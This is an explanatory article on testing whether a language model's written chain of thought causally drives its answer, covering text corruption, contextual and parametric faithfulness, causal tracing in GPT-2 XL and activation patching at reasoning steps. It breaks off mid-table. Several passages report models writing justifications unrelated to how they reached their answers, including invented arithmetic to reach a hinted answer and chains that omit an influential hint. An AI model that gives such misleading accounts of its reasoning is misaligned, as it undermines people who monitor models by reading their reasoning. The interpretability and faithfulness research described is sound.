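# Causal tracing and knowledge editing as tests of whether reasoning steps drive a language model's answer

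## Written reasoning, stored knowledge and what a causal test must separate

Before a large language model gives a final answer, it can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. This often makes answers to multi-step problems more accurate. Many researchers also read the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. That reading may be wrong, because something other than the written steps may have produced the answer. One way to test this is to change something the chain of thought mentions and check whether the answer changes too. Researchers can change the written words. They can also work inside the model, using causal tracing to look for the internal states that carry a fact,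 or knowledge editing to rewrite a fact in the model's parameters.

### Activations, weights and a running example

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token position by a list of numbers, the hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates to them. Attention moves information between positions, so that the hidden state at a late token can take in what stands earlier in the text. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, using two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Leaving out some rescaling, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

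$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + W_2^{(l)}\,\sigma\big(W_1^{(l)}(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

where $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention, $\sigma$ the nonlinear function, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ the two matrices. After the last layer the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

Hidden states and the outputs of attention and MLP layers are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. The matrices are weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. What a model retains from its training data is in the weights. A chain of thought is part of the input, so it can affect the answer only through activations.

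Asked "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", a model might write, "The tallest building in the world is the Burj Khalifa. The Burj Khalifa is located in the UAE. The answer is the UAE." Each sentence is a reasoning step. This is a two-hop question because it chains two facts, and the object of the first (the Burj Khalifa) is the subject of the second. Researchers often write such facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Burj Khalifa, is located in, UAE). By the time the model answers, the second fact is both written in the context, where the model can access it through attention, and stored in the weights.

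### Two routes from question to answer

A simple causal graph has two possible routes from the question to the answer. One passes through the written steps, and the other passes through internal computation, whatever the written steps contain. The architecture permits both because the model can attend to both the question and the written steps.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested whether the written steps or the instruction determined the answer by changing one and holding the other fixed, and found that this depends on the task as well as the model. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, fell from 74.2% to 1.8% when they put random digits into the written steps. Rewording the instruction, or adding a misleading suggestion to it, made almost no difference. When the same model added large numbers,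 corrupted steps lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while a wrong answer suggested in the instruction lowered it to 22.8%.

Models have become much better at reasoning internally since then. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, had models answer questions without any written reasoning, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, and 60% when the prompt included meaningless filler tokens. Performance also depends on how a model acquired the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models fine-tuned on invented facts, so that they could not have memorised the combinations. These models failed to chain two invented facts but could sometimes chain an invented fact with a natural one.

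The running example is probably an easy case, because "the tallest building in the world" may be familiar enough to work almost as a name. Greenblatt left out descriptions that work this way, such as "17th US president" for Andrew Johnson, because a question that uses one is closer to one hop than two.

Internal computation produces the chain of thought as well as the answer, so the same three sentences about the Burj Khalifa could relate to the answer in different ways. They may be a cause of it, if the model takes "UAE" from the sentence it has just written. They may instead accurately report a computation that would have given the same answer without them, if the hidden states already represented the building and the country before the first sentence began. Or they may be a justification added afterwards, if the answer came from, say, a hint in the prompt or a loose association between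 skyscrapers and the Gulf, and the facts about the Burj Khalifa played no part.

Barez and colleagues describe a justification of this sort. Experimenters gave a model a trigonometry problem with an added hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4, and an analysis of its internals showed that the written steps had little effect on the answer.

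Evidence also suggests that some answers form well before the written reasoning reaches them. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer partway through its reasoning. On mostly recall-based questions, the probes could predict the answer near the start, long before a second model that saw only the text could. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved together. If a probe can predict an answer early, the answer probably didn't depend on the later text. But a probe doesn't show which stored knowledge produced the answer, so it can't be used to determine whether the text is a report or a justification.

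### Corrupting the text

The most common test of the written route is to damage the text and check whether the answer changes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, list the main versions: cut the chain short, insert a mistake into one step and let the model rewrite the rest, paraphrase part of it, or replace all of it with meaningless symbols. They score the result by how far the probability of the original answer falls. Paraphrase differs from the other three because an answer that depends on the meaning of the text should survive it. In the running example, a tester might change the first step to "The tallest building in the world is the Shanghai Tower." If the model then answers "China", the written step has influenced the answer.

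Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used this test to find out when the text matters. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. In one example, they changed "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" so that she bought 7, for a total of 12. The model could carry on to 8 without comment, point out and correct the mistake, or continue with 12. Jia and Mu used seven kinds of corruption at three positions in the chain, which gave 21,238 continuations for their main model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

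| Questions | Gemma's accuracy before corruption | Gemma follows the mistake | Llama follows the mistake | DeepSeek distillation follows the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama carried mistakes in the text into their answers more often on harder questions. Difficulty is not the only difference between the rows, however, because only the school mathematics questions received numerical corruptions. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. Wrong numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics and 64.5% on hard multi-step arithmetic, while corruptions in words misled it in 6.5% and 18.6%. Within MMLU, where the format never varies, the rate ranged from 7.5%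 on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. The DeepSeek distillation, which learned from the output of a model trained specifically to reason, followed mistakes much less often and does not fit the pattern neatly.

The ordering of the benchmarks is more reliable than the exact rates. A language model classified the continuations, and its split between silent recovery and open correction changed greatly with the wording of its instructions. Two human annotators agreed in all 500 sampled cases on whether a continuation had followed the mistake, but in a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard they found that 24% had, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. That 24% is still higher than the annotators' rates for MMLU (15%) and school mathematics (0%). All three models tested are small by current standards.

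A changed answer can also have a trivial cause. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked solutions that ended with a line stating the answer, and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so the small model had mostly been copying the last line. When Garcia put a wrong final answer after correct reasoning, models of 3 to 7 billion parameters followed it in 63% to 100% of cases, but a 32-billion-parameter model did so in only about 1%.

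Jia and Mu cut their chains before the final line, which removes most of this problem, but one of their corruptions still asserts a wrong option. That corruption was the most effective on MMLU, where it misled Gemma 31.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a corruption that only contradicts a factual premise. The rate for the contradicted premise also rose to 32.4% on the harder questions, so copied answers do not explain the effect of difficulty.

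An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Suppose the chain of thought also contains the sentence "Dubai, where the Burj Khalifa stands, is in the UAE." Corrupting either sentence alone may do nothing, because the other still supplies the country. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step $s$ twice, once with the earlier steps $C$ intact and once with a corrupted version $C'$ in their place. With $s'$ as the corrupted step and $y^*$ as the original answer, the two effects are

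$$P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s') \quad\text{and}\quad P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')$$

and the score of the step is the average of their sizes. The first is large when the answer needs the step, the other when the step can support the answer without help from the earlier ones. Even with this allowance, only 2.3% of the steps that a distilled Qwen model wrote on competition mathematics scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

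### Contextual and parametric faithfulness

All of these tests leave the model's weights unchanged. If "The Burj Khalifa is located in the UAE" is deleted from the chain of thought, the model can still retrieve the fact from its weights, as it presumably did when it wrote the sentence. The answer may therefore stay the same even if the model needs that fact to reach it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, and add that an inserted mistake may override stored knowledge that had determined the original answer. They call text corruption "inherently flawed" as a test of faithfulness. This seems too harsh if the aim is to learn how the written words affect the answer, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading them. But corrupting the text doesn't show whether the answer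 depends on stored knowledge.

Contextual faithfulness is the degree to which the answer depends on the written reasoning. Parametric faithfulness is the degree to which the answer depends on the matching knowledge stored in the model's weights. To test parametric faithfulness, researchers have to change the weights, for example by editing a fact or by unlearning a reasoning step, which means further training that makes the step less likely. Tutek and colleagues then ask for a direct answer, since a chain of thought left in the context could reintroduce the erased fact. This limits the test to the computation behind the direct answer, and a model may reach the same answer differently when it reasons in writing.

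In the running example, a tester could change the written sentence to "The Burj Khalifa is located in Qatar". Alternatively, the tester could leave the text alone, remove the Burj Khalifa's location from the model's weights, and ask for a direct answer. If both interventions work exactly as intended, four outcomes are possible.

| Where the answer comes from | After the change to the text | After the change to the weights |
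|---|---|---|
| The written sentence when there is one, otherwise the stored fact | Qatar | no longer the UAE |
| The written sentence when there is one, otherwise a separate association between "tallest building" and the UAE | Qatar | UAE |
| The stored fact, whatever the text says | UAE | no longer the UAE |
| The separate association, whatever the text says | UAE | UAE |

The model in the second row passes the contextual test because its written reasoning drives the answer. It fails the parametric test because its direct answer does not depend on the stored fact behind that reasoning. In the third row, the written reasoning has no influence on the answer, so it fails the contextual test, but it passes the parametric test because it correctly states the knowledge that the model used.

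Measurements on real models also diverge. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, examined chains of thought that did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. Their contextual test replaced each chain with an ellipsis, and their parametric test unlearned its steps one at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least half of the chains they could test by unlearning contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. Gemma-3-4b-it showed the opposite pattern, responding more to changes in the text and less to unlearning. The samples may explain part of the gap, because the unlearning test covered only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

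Sun and colleagues found a closer connection in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. About 95% of the chains that passed their parametric test were also contextually faithful, which would make the case in the third row of the table rare. Training a model towards parametric faithfulness also raised contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. In their contextual tests, Sun and colleagues counted any fall in the probability of the original answer, whereas Zaman and Srivastava counted only changed answers, and a looser criterion will find more overlap.

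## How causal tracing locates the activations that carry a fact

To rewrite or erase the knowledge behind a reasoning step, researchers first need some idea of where in the model to intervene. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for such places with a method they called causal tracing. They damaged the input so that the model no longer gave the correct fact, then restored internal activations one at a time to see which ones brought it back. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Researchers now use many versions of activation patching, including some that patch at the tokens of a written reasoning step, but the original causal tracing method deals with a single fact and no written reasoning.

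### Three runs of one prompt

The model is GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. One prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the experimenter records the hidden state at every token and every layer.

In the corrupted run, the model receives the same prompt and turns its tokens into vectors, called embeddings. The experimenter then adds random numbers to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". These numbers come from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The embeddings of "is in downtown" are left unchanged. The model therefore still has the relation but has lost most of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.

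The last run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one token and layer, the experimenter replaces the corrupted hidden state with the one recorded in the clean run, then lets the model finish without further changes. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, the restored state carries information that helps the model produce it. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of effects.

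### Total and indirect effects

Let $o$ be the correct answer, $P(o)$ its probability in the clean run and $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is the damage done by the noise:

$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o)$$

The indirect effect of the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, at token $i$ and layer $l$, is the part of the probability that comes back when the experimenter restores only that state:

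$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | TE = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Layer 15 restored at the last token of "Space Needle" | 0.35 | IE = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 |
| Layer 15 restored at "is" | 0.11 | IE = 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01 |
| Final layer restored at "downtown" | 0.60 | IE = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |

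The bottom row would show full recovery for any prompt, because the model computes its prediction directly from that state. A large effect there therefore doesn't indicate where the fact came from. Indirect effects don't add up to the total effect. Information restored at layer 15 passes to layer 16, so restoring either layer's state can have much the same result.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) divides the indirect effect by the total effect for each fact, because noise does more damage in some models than in others. In the example, the state at the end of "Space Needle" recovers 0.25/0.50, or 50%, of what the noise removed.

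### Results in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, using ten samples of noise for each. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They report this drop, the average total effect, as 18.6%.

They found strong effects at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which they expected because the model is about to answer there. They also found strong effects at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single hidden state at layer 15 had an average indirect effect of 8.7%, nearly half the total. Layer 15 is more than 30 layers before the output, and in the Space Needle prompt, the subject's last token comes before the words "is in downtown". Each token can only draw on earlier ones, so the model first has the whole name available at the name's last token.

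To separate the roles of attention and MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored the MLP contributions alone, then the attention contributions alone. Restoring either in a single layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, the average indirect effect was 6.6% for the MLP contributions and 1.6% for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The 6.6% comes from restoring ten MLP layers and the 8.7% from restoring one hidden state, so the two figures aren't shares of the same effect.

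Some facts also differ from the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from a French title and may not have recalled anything about the person.

### Disabling the MLP layers' response

Restoring a hidden state doesn't show which later computations use it. Meng and colleagues therefore ran a variant in which the restored state could not change the MLP layers' contributions. They first recorded each MLP layer's contribution at the last subject token in the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean hidden state at that token as before, but held the MLP contributions in the layers above at their corrupted values. Attention could still read the restored state and carry its information elsewhere.

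Under this restriction, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues saw no such change from lower to higher layers when they disabled attention in the same way. A low-layer state probably identifies the subject, but the middle MLP layers must still convert it into a form the model can use to produce "Seattle", and this conversion is complete by the higher layers. Plain tracing could not establish this because it only showed that useful information was present at a certain point.

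Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these results that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject at its last token and add properties of the subject that the model learned in training. These additions would accumulate over several layers, and attention in the upper layers would copy the result to the end of the prompt. Given the prompt "The Burj Khalifa is located in the", the model would add the building's location while processing the last token of "Khalifa". They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

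At that point the model has not yet read which property the sentence is about, so the MLP layers presumably have to add many properties at once. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) supports this. It reports that early MLP layers add many attributes to the last subject token's representation, information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and attention then extracts the attribute that fits. The attention heads that do this (separate units within an attention layer) often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. When they do, attention does more than copy what the MLP layers retrieved, and it may store part of the fact.

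### How the corruption affects the result

Tracing can only detect differences between the clean run and the corrupted run, so its results depend heavily on how the experimenter corrupts the input. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise's standard deviation from three times that of the embeddings to an equal value, the total effect became too small to divide among internal states. Uniform noise, and noise matched to the actual distribution of embeddings, gave smaller but usable effects. When they also corrupted the token after the subject, the last subject token still stood out, so its importance does not come merely from being the last corrupted token.

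All of these corruptions are random noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) instead replaced the subject with a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in", and compared this with Gaussian noise on 145 pairs of prompts. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, two to five times higher than the peak with replacement, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

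Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the correct name to the output, and on clean prompts they direct 58% of their attention to it. Under noise, they direct 26% to the correct name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them repaired the answer completely after a name replacement but only about halfway after noise.

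The two corruptions also remove different information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping one subject for another misses any component that treats both alike. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous landmark in a European city, while noise removes that too. Some of the extra effect under noise may therefore come from real computation that isn't specific to the fact. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacement where a suitable substitute of the same token length exists.

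Later work also suggests that the early layers are most sensitive to this choice. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which studies phrases that make a model change language, noise and neutral replacement words gave similar results in late layers but different results in early ones. For factual recall, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) removes the subject with a method called optimal ablation instead of noise, and this locates the relevant components more precisely.

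### How many layers to restore, and what to measure

Meng and colleagues had to restore ten MLP layers together to see a substantial effect. Zhang and Nanda tested whether restoring neighbouring MLP layers together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. With the original noise and probability measure, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the peak from the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak.

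The layers in a window may work together, each building on what the one below has added. Restoring them all at once may also keep corrupted information from passing through the window. Either way, a peak "at layer 17" with a ten-layer window means that the layers around it matter jointly, and it is weak evidence that layer 17 itself holds anything.

The measure of success matters as well. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. For a correct answer $r$ and a wrong alternative $r'$,

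$$\text{LD}(r, r') = \text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r')$$

so that, for the Eiffel Tower, the measure would be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The two measures can rank activations differently because the conversion to probabilities is not linear. If the logit of the right answer rises by 1 and all the others stay the same, a probability of 1% becomes about 2.7%, while a probability of 30% becomes about 54%. Probability therefore makes the strongest sites look even stronger.

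This affects the claim that the last subject token is special. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of MLP layers at that token by their effect at the middle tokens of the subject. A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise and the logit difference, the last token no longer has the largest effect. Probability also tends to miss components that work against the right answer, because once corruption has pushed the probability close to zero, it can barely fall further. The logit difference doesn't have this limit, but it depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks for comparison.

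### Restoring a state and breaking one

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a damaged run. An experimenter can also do the reverse and put a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. If either of two internal states can supply "UAE", restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing, as happens when two written sentences both name the country. If the model needs both states, restoring one alone does nothing, and corrupting either one destroys the answer.

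A causal trace can therefore find a state that would be enough to produce the answer but that the model could do without, and it can miss a state that the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a restored state at a given layer already reflects clean computation in every layer below. In the Space Needle prompt, the effect at layer 15 may depend on important computation in layers 0 to 14 that the experimenter never restored separately.

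### Newer models

The two sites also appear in models other than GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues found them in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers played a larger part in those models. Park and Jo found them in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out.

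Park and Jo saw an additional effect of attention in Qwen's early layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) had examined this effect in more detail in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* When they restored activations, early attention stood out at the last subject token in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, while early MLP layers stood out there in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. They then severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

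| Model | Loss when attention is severed | Loss when MLP layers are severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure the Qwen models depend on MLP layers about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because information can travel by other attention routes. When they set the output of several attention layers to zero, the Qwen models produced fewer words that fit the subject. They conclude that these models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention. That conclusion seems too strong, because early attention may only be gathering the pieces of the subject's name at its last token, as Meng and colleagues suggested for GPT-J. Zeroing its output would then do the same damage wherever the fact is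 stored.

Other results cast doubt on a clear separation between the roles of early MLP layers and late attention, even in the older models. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, report no such separation for many individual facts, or when they traced grammatical agreement.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how many layers a model needs to recall a fact. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the representation of Merkel through selected layers only and gave the skipped layers activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. Across 2,000 facts per model, the shortest routes they found that still gave the right answer averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding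 as a step. This fits the idea that information accumulates over several layers, and it is evidence against treating a causal tracing peak as the place where a fact is stored. About 80% of the facts also had a second, deeper route, though Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not use it in an ordinary run. Only a third of the main routes in LLaMA skipped a layer, compared with 79% in Qwen, so the title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA.

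Many large models now replace each MLP layer with smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced facts in two such models at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, one expert accounted for about half of the recovery at layer 44. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, the expert they singled out recovered less than the other active experts at the layer they chose, and only the pair together stood out from other pairs. Restoring a whole layer would not have shown this difference, because it would have looked successful in both models.

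### From activations to stored knowledge

All of these experiments copy or block activations without changing the weights. They show where information about a fact is present and has an effect in particular runs. Concluding that a layer's weights store the fact requires a further inference. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes tracing as a way to find representations in the model's computation that contain information about the correct answer.

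The MLP layers at the end of "Khalifa" could have a large indirect effect because their weights supply the link to the UAE, because they strengthen a link that earlier layers have already supplied, or because they convert the name into a form that lets attention heads supply the link later. The severing experiment shows that the middle MLP layers are necessary for the effect of an early state, but it doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to activation patching in general, because a component can look critical when it collects or amplifies signals from elsewhere. They instead copy the weights of individual components from a specialised model into a base model with the same architecture. They have applied this method to instruction following, and found that the components whose weights mattered were mostly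 in shallow layers, while attention heads in later layers gathered and routed their signals.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that in causal tracing, an activation counts as representing "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" almost entirely because of its effect on outputs such as "Paris". The trace for Madame de Montesson suggests that a loose association between a French title and a French city can have that effect too, so a trace may not show that an activation represents a fact.

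Meng and colleagues recognised that they could not determine where facts are stored by tracing alone, so they tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts in the weights of a middle MLP layer. The edits worked, but later research found almost no correlation between the size of a layer's effect in causal tracing and how well edits to that layer work.

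## Tracing and patching activations at a written reasoning step

The original causal tracing experiments corrupted a subject's name in the prompt. To test a written reasoning step, researchers usually leave the question unchanged and replace the hidden states at the step's tokens.

Suppose a model has written "The tallest building in the world is the Burj Khalifa" and is about to name the country. The experimenter runs the model on another prompt that makes it write "Shanghai Tower" in the same place, and records the hidden states there. In the original run, the experimenter then replaces the hidden states at "Burj Khalifa" with the recorded ones and lets the model continue. The text still reads "Burj Khalifa". If the model now answers "China", its answer depended on the hidden states at that step.

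### Tokens, source runs, layers and controls

Patching only the words that state a step's result could miss relevant information that the model keeps in other tokens. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studies how a suggestion in the prompt affects a model's judgement of whether someone was in the wrong. Patching the question and the filler tokens in the response (spaces, line breaks and, in one model, punctuation) recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the suggestion's effect as patching the same number of random tokens.

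What a patch can show depends on which run the experimenter copies the states from. States from a run with a different step change the step's content, while states from a run without reasoning remove it. Some researchers instead copy states from a chain of thought into a run where the model must answer directly. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does this on school mathematics, copying the hidden state of a single reasoning token to the end of a prompt that asks only for the answer. A correct answer then shows that the state contained useful information, but not that the model used that information when it wrote the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same method and notes that a state can produce the right answer even when its original chain ended in a wrong one.

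The transferred information may not be specific to the problem either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested a model with half a billion parameters on 32 word problems. They copied the outputs of attention heads from written solutions into runs without reasoning. Copying single heads had little effect, but copying a set of heads together moved the output towards that of the run with reasoning. Outputs taken from a different problem also had some effect, and the content of a particular step can't explain that.

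The choice of layer matters because a patched state can affect later tokens only through attention in higher layers. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a two-layer model in which patches after the first layer redirected up to 89% of predictions and patches after the second redirected none. Patching a very low layer is almost the same as replacing the word. Researchers therefore usually patch many layers in turn and focus mainly on the middle ones.

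Researchers also need to know how much any patch of that size would disturb the model, so they usually patch the same number of tokens at random positions as a control. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein split hidden states into features and copied those that differed most between a run with worked examples and a run without them. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, this raised the probability of the correct answer, but randomly chosen features often raised it more. Without the random control, the improvement would have looked like evidence that the selected features had more effect on the answer than others.

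### From lower confidence to a predicted answer

The weakest criterion for a positive result is a fall in the model's confidence. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with normalised logit difference decay. They corrupt one step in the text, delete all later steps, and compare the logit of the correct answer with that of its strongest competitor:

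$$\text{LD} = \frac{\text{logit(correct)} - \text{logit(best wrong)}}{S}, \qquad \text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

Here $S$ is the typical spread of the model's logits, which makes the margins of different models comparable. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75.

On school mathematics, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had average scores ranging from 61.5 to 96.7. On logic puzzles about invented categories, DeepSeek-Coder scored 84.3 and Llama 3.1 scored 20.6, while Gemma 2 scored −52.5 because it became more confident in the right answer after the corruption. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning was a rationalisation added afterwards. But a large negative score still means that the text affected the answer, though in an unexpected direction. They acknowledge that a score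 near zero is ambiguous too, because the steps before the corrupted one may already have been enough to produce the answer.

Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage, at 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Their results for individual models and tasks range from about 63% to 100%. At 100%, the most influential step is the last one, so there are no later steps for the model to ignore.

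A stricter criterion requires the answer to change, but the patch may change it simply by disrupting the computation. If the model answers "France" instead of "China" after the Shanghai Tower patch, the result meets this criterion without suggesting that the model used the new building to find a country.

Under the strictest criterion, flip-to-target, a patch succeeds only if the model gives the answer that the altered step implies. The experimenter works out this answer in advance. In the example, only "China" would count. Random damage is unlikely to produce that answer, so getting it is evidence that the model used the content of the step.

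The target also has to differ from other answers that the patch might carry over. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) gives an example from a model that handles images and text. The original run has an intermediate value of 2 and then adds 3. The patch comes from a run with an intermediate value of 12 and a final answer of 11. A model that uses the new intermediate value should answer 15, while an answer of 11 would suggest that it copied the other run's final answer. Of 384 such patches, none produced the target and 24 produced the other run's final answer. Under a looser criterion, those 24 could have counted as successes.

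However, flip-to-target can miss real dependence. A model that detects and corrects a conflict, or ends up between the two answers, fails the test even though the step affected it.

### The same steps tested in the text and inside the model

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) applied the flip-to-target criterion to steps that models wrote themselves. Each prompt contained facts about made-up words, in the form "The r of X is Y", and a question that required chaining two to six of them. The model had to write each intermediate word on a numbered line before answering.

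For every step, they prepared a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the model would write a different word at that step. The original prompt already contained the facts needed to continue from that word, so each change implied one definite answer. They recorded the hidden states at the new word, used them to replace those at the old word in the original run, one layer at a time, and let the model write the rest. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly and in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B.

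Their main results for Qwen3-4B come from patches at layer 8 of 36.

| Intervention | Answers that flipped to the target |
|---|---|
| Patch at the written step | 76.9% |
| Same states patched at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch at the underlying fact in the prompt, after which the model writes the whole chain again | 83% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |
| Replacing the word in the text | 88.2% |

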